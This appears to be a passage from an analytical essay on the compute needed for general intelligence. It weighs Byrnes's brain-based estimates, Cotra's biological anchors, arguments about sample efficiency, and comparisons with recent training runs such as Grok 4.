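Byrnes expects far lower requirements. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer from January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers have already found the right algorithm and spent about three years making it efficient.

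Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on the compute needed for general intelligence. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses per second, and allows one operation for each. A program that used the brain's methods could need fewer operations because it wouldn't have to simulate the biology. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes suggests that leaving out the biology may reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

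He illustrates the difference with old video games. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulating it perfectly took a computer running at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but imperfect yet playable emulators ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. If most of the detail in a neuron is as irrelevant to thinking as the console's exact timing is to playing, an AI needs far less compute than a faithful copy of the brain would.

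Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit in the 24 gigabytes of an RTX 4090. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after considering Kim Peek, who was said to have memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Cannell thinks the memory for training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because storing knowledge more compactly requires extra computation. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after Cannell's criticism, but kept his overall estimate after the 2024 correction.

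Byrnes also expects training to take little compute. Raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes attributes the difference to the algorithms, and by 2025 he guessed that one gaming graphics card could even train a human-level AI from scratch.

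At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain does 6.3 × 10²² operations in twenty years (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), and the card would need about 24 years to do as many. If a program could save a factor of 100, training would take about three months. Byrnes doesn't justify that saving, and the prediction about training therefore depends on it much more than the prediction about running does.

How much compute general intelligence needs matters a lot to anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring data centres. When Byrnes wrote, people had reportedly bought 130,000 RTX 4090s, and no regulator could track what each card was doing.

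In a reply to a June 2026 LessWrong essay, Byrnes says he expects low compute requirements mainly because of his estimate of how much the brain computes, and that sample efficiency matters less. He doesn't base his estimate of those requirements on small game networks, so evidence against the Atari argument hardly affects his case. His case depends on whether someone can find the brain's learning algorithm and run it efficiently on a chip.

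### Buying sample efficiency with compute

The essay that Byrnes was answering draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same Atari programs. It argues that most known ways of learning from less data need more computation per piece of data. EfficientZero replays its recordings and plans ahead, other methods generate new training text, and larger networks do more arithmetic on every example. The essay concludes that training a general intelligence will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming card can supply. Its conclusion about running one is more tentative, since a trained system can be much smaller than the one that produced it.

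DQN and EfficientZero fit this account. EfficientZero reached a similar average score with 500 times less play, but it used about 17 times as many operations (5 × 10¹⁷, compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ for DQN). So far, extra computation has saved much less data in language models. Kim and colleagues could reduce the data needed by only about a factor of five, even with thousands of times as much computation on a fixed text.

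But saving data doesn't always require more compute. Adding the consistency loss to EfficientZero roughly tripled its median score, and most of the program's computation goes into search, which it would do without that loss. According to the essay, some discoveries save both data and compute, but researchers are likely to use up the easy ones, after which further savings in data will usually require more compute.

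Human learning is the hardest case for this view. By 18, a person has learned from about 75,000 times less language than the largest Llama 3.1 model and, on the central estimate, has used about 60 times less compute. If extra compute alone explained people's sample efficiency, they should have used more compute than the model. In the essay's defense, one could reply that the brain inherited useful structure, that the central estimate is too low, or that Llama learned a much wider range of facts. Each of these may be partly true, but the comparison is also consistent with the brain having a better algorithm.

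Patel argues for that possibility in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he places people on a different scaling curve from current models. He gives a good argument that larger copies of those models won't learn like people, but it doesn't show whether learning on the other curve takes more or less compute. A better algorithm might run on a gaming computer, as Byrnes expects, or it might need a lot of planning and replay.

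Patel also doubts that AI has to become sample-efficient to be useful. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficient learning may therefore matter little for tasks that are common enough to train for in advance, but it matters more in jobs where people face new problems every day.

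### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast when a company could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the compute needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One anchor is the computation a brain does in a lifetime. Another is all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

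The anchors to which she gave the most weight combine a network that computes about as much per second as a brain with the data needs of machine learning. In simplified form,

training compute = F · H · S

F is the number of operations the network does per second of experience. S is the number of samples it needs. H is the effective horizon, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. H is about a second if the network gets feedback on every word it predicts, but could be months if it is learning to run a company.

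Sample efficiency enters through S. Cotra estimated it from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their number of parameters, not from how much experience people need. As a rough example, take F as 10¹⁵ and suppose that a network with 10¹⁴ parameters needs one sample per parameter. With a horizon of one second, training takes

10¹⁵ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10²⁹ FLOP

and with a horizon of an hour it takes 3.6 × 10³². A person lives through only about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30. If the network could learn from that much experience, the total would fall to 10²⁴. The whole difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁹ comes from the assumption about data.

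That is why some people saw EfficientZero as evidence for earlier dates. If machines can learn an Atari game from as little play as people, perhaps a brain-sized network wouldn't need 10¹⁴ samples either. But EfficientZero has only three million parameters and gets frequent rewards in most of the games where it does well. Cotra's estimate depends on how data needs grow with network size and horizon, which we can't learn from one small network's results on short games. Byrnes thinks the lifetime anchor deserves much more weight for a different reason, which is that training a network corresponds to one person's learning and writing its code corresponds to evolution.

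Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay from December 2021. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the total for one is no basis for predicting the total for the other. The amount an AI needs depends on the algorithm, which researchers keep changing. For the same reason, the brain's 20-watt power consumption is little help in predicting how much electricity an AI will use.

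*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes his guess that human researchers might eventually get general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, although it could take them a hundred or a thousand years. He adds that a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the second claim because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

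Karnofsky defended using the anchors to set loose bounds instead of picking a date. If even a wasteful method would become affordable by 2060, a better one could only bring the date forward. That use seems reasonable, provided the wasteful method would work. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050 in the original report, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

### Present training runs

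Companies can now test some of these views because they already train models with more compute than a human brain probably uses in a lifetime. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a similar figure, 3 × 10²⁶, for a leading training run in 2026. Neither figure comes from the companies.

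| Reference amount | FLOP | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Brain over 20 years, Byrnes's upper bound | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times more |
| Brain over 30 years, central estimate | 10²⁴ | 500 times more |
| Human lifetime, Cannell's estimate | 10²⁵ | 50 times more |
| Brain over 30 years, top of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | 5 times more |
| Cotra's method, example with a one-second horizon | 10²⁹ | 200 times less |

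Grok 4's training run used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, for any brain speed in Carlsmith's main range. If the brain performed 10²¹ FLOP/s, the run would have used only about 1/2,000 of a lifetime's computation, but few of the estimates Carlsmith collected support a figure that high.

With an interface suited to it, GPT-6 Astra works out most unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person. But leading models still need large amounts of expert-made data for many new skills, and they don't keep learning from their work the way an employee does. People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence, so it isn't clear which forecasts have already failed.

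The surplus of compute is a problem for the Atari argument. If general intelligence needs far less compute than a brain uses, companies have had enough for years without building it. The argument can hold only if the obstacle is the algorithm, but small game networks were supposed to show that existing algorithms were already close to human efficiency.

Byrnes accepts that the obstacle is the algorithm. He doesn't consider current models to be general intelligence in his sense, and he sees their heavy use of compute as a sign that they learn wastefully. He would expect a run with 8,000 times his upper bound from companies that lack the right method. This makes his view hard to test. A program that learned a wide range of skills on one gaming card would prove him right, but failure to build one could always mean that nobody has found the algorithm yet.

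Cannell's proportional rule is harder to reconcile with current models. Grok 4 is at 50 times his human total, so under the rule it should be clearly more capable than a person across the board, not just at some things. He could reply that current models lack the storage his rule assumes. He gives the brain a capacity of 10¹⁵ bits, while a model with 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each has 8 × 10¹³, about a twelfth as much. If so, companies have spent their compute on too much data and too few parameters. His forecast of human-level AI between 2026 and 2032 could still prove right.

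The June 2026 essay makes a similar point about storage, describing the brain as a very large network trained on little data. The essay's minimum compute is also within companies' reach. An RTX 4090 does about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and the minimum is 1,000 times that, or 2.6 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. So the essay's author is betting that compute has to go into larger networks, world models and replay. The prediction would fail if these didn't help much at the scale companies can already afford.

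Patel would say that the extra compute has mostly gone into covering more tasks with more data. That explains why models are excellent at common work but slow to acquire uncommon skills. Astra's quick learning within a session is the best evidence against his view, but Astra loses what it learned when the session ends, and Patel is mainly concerned with learning that lasts.

Cotra's method only partly fits what current models can do. In the example with a one-second horizon, Grok 4 is still short of the requirement by a factor of 200, which can explain why current models fall short of people. With a one-hour horizon, the shortfall would be a factor of almost a million, yet current models can already do many tasks that take a person hours. Either models can learn long tasks mostly from short-horizon training, such as predicting the next word, or they need far fewer samples than the method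 assumes. Yudkowsky would reply that we should expect such mismatches from an estimate that starts with biology.
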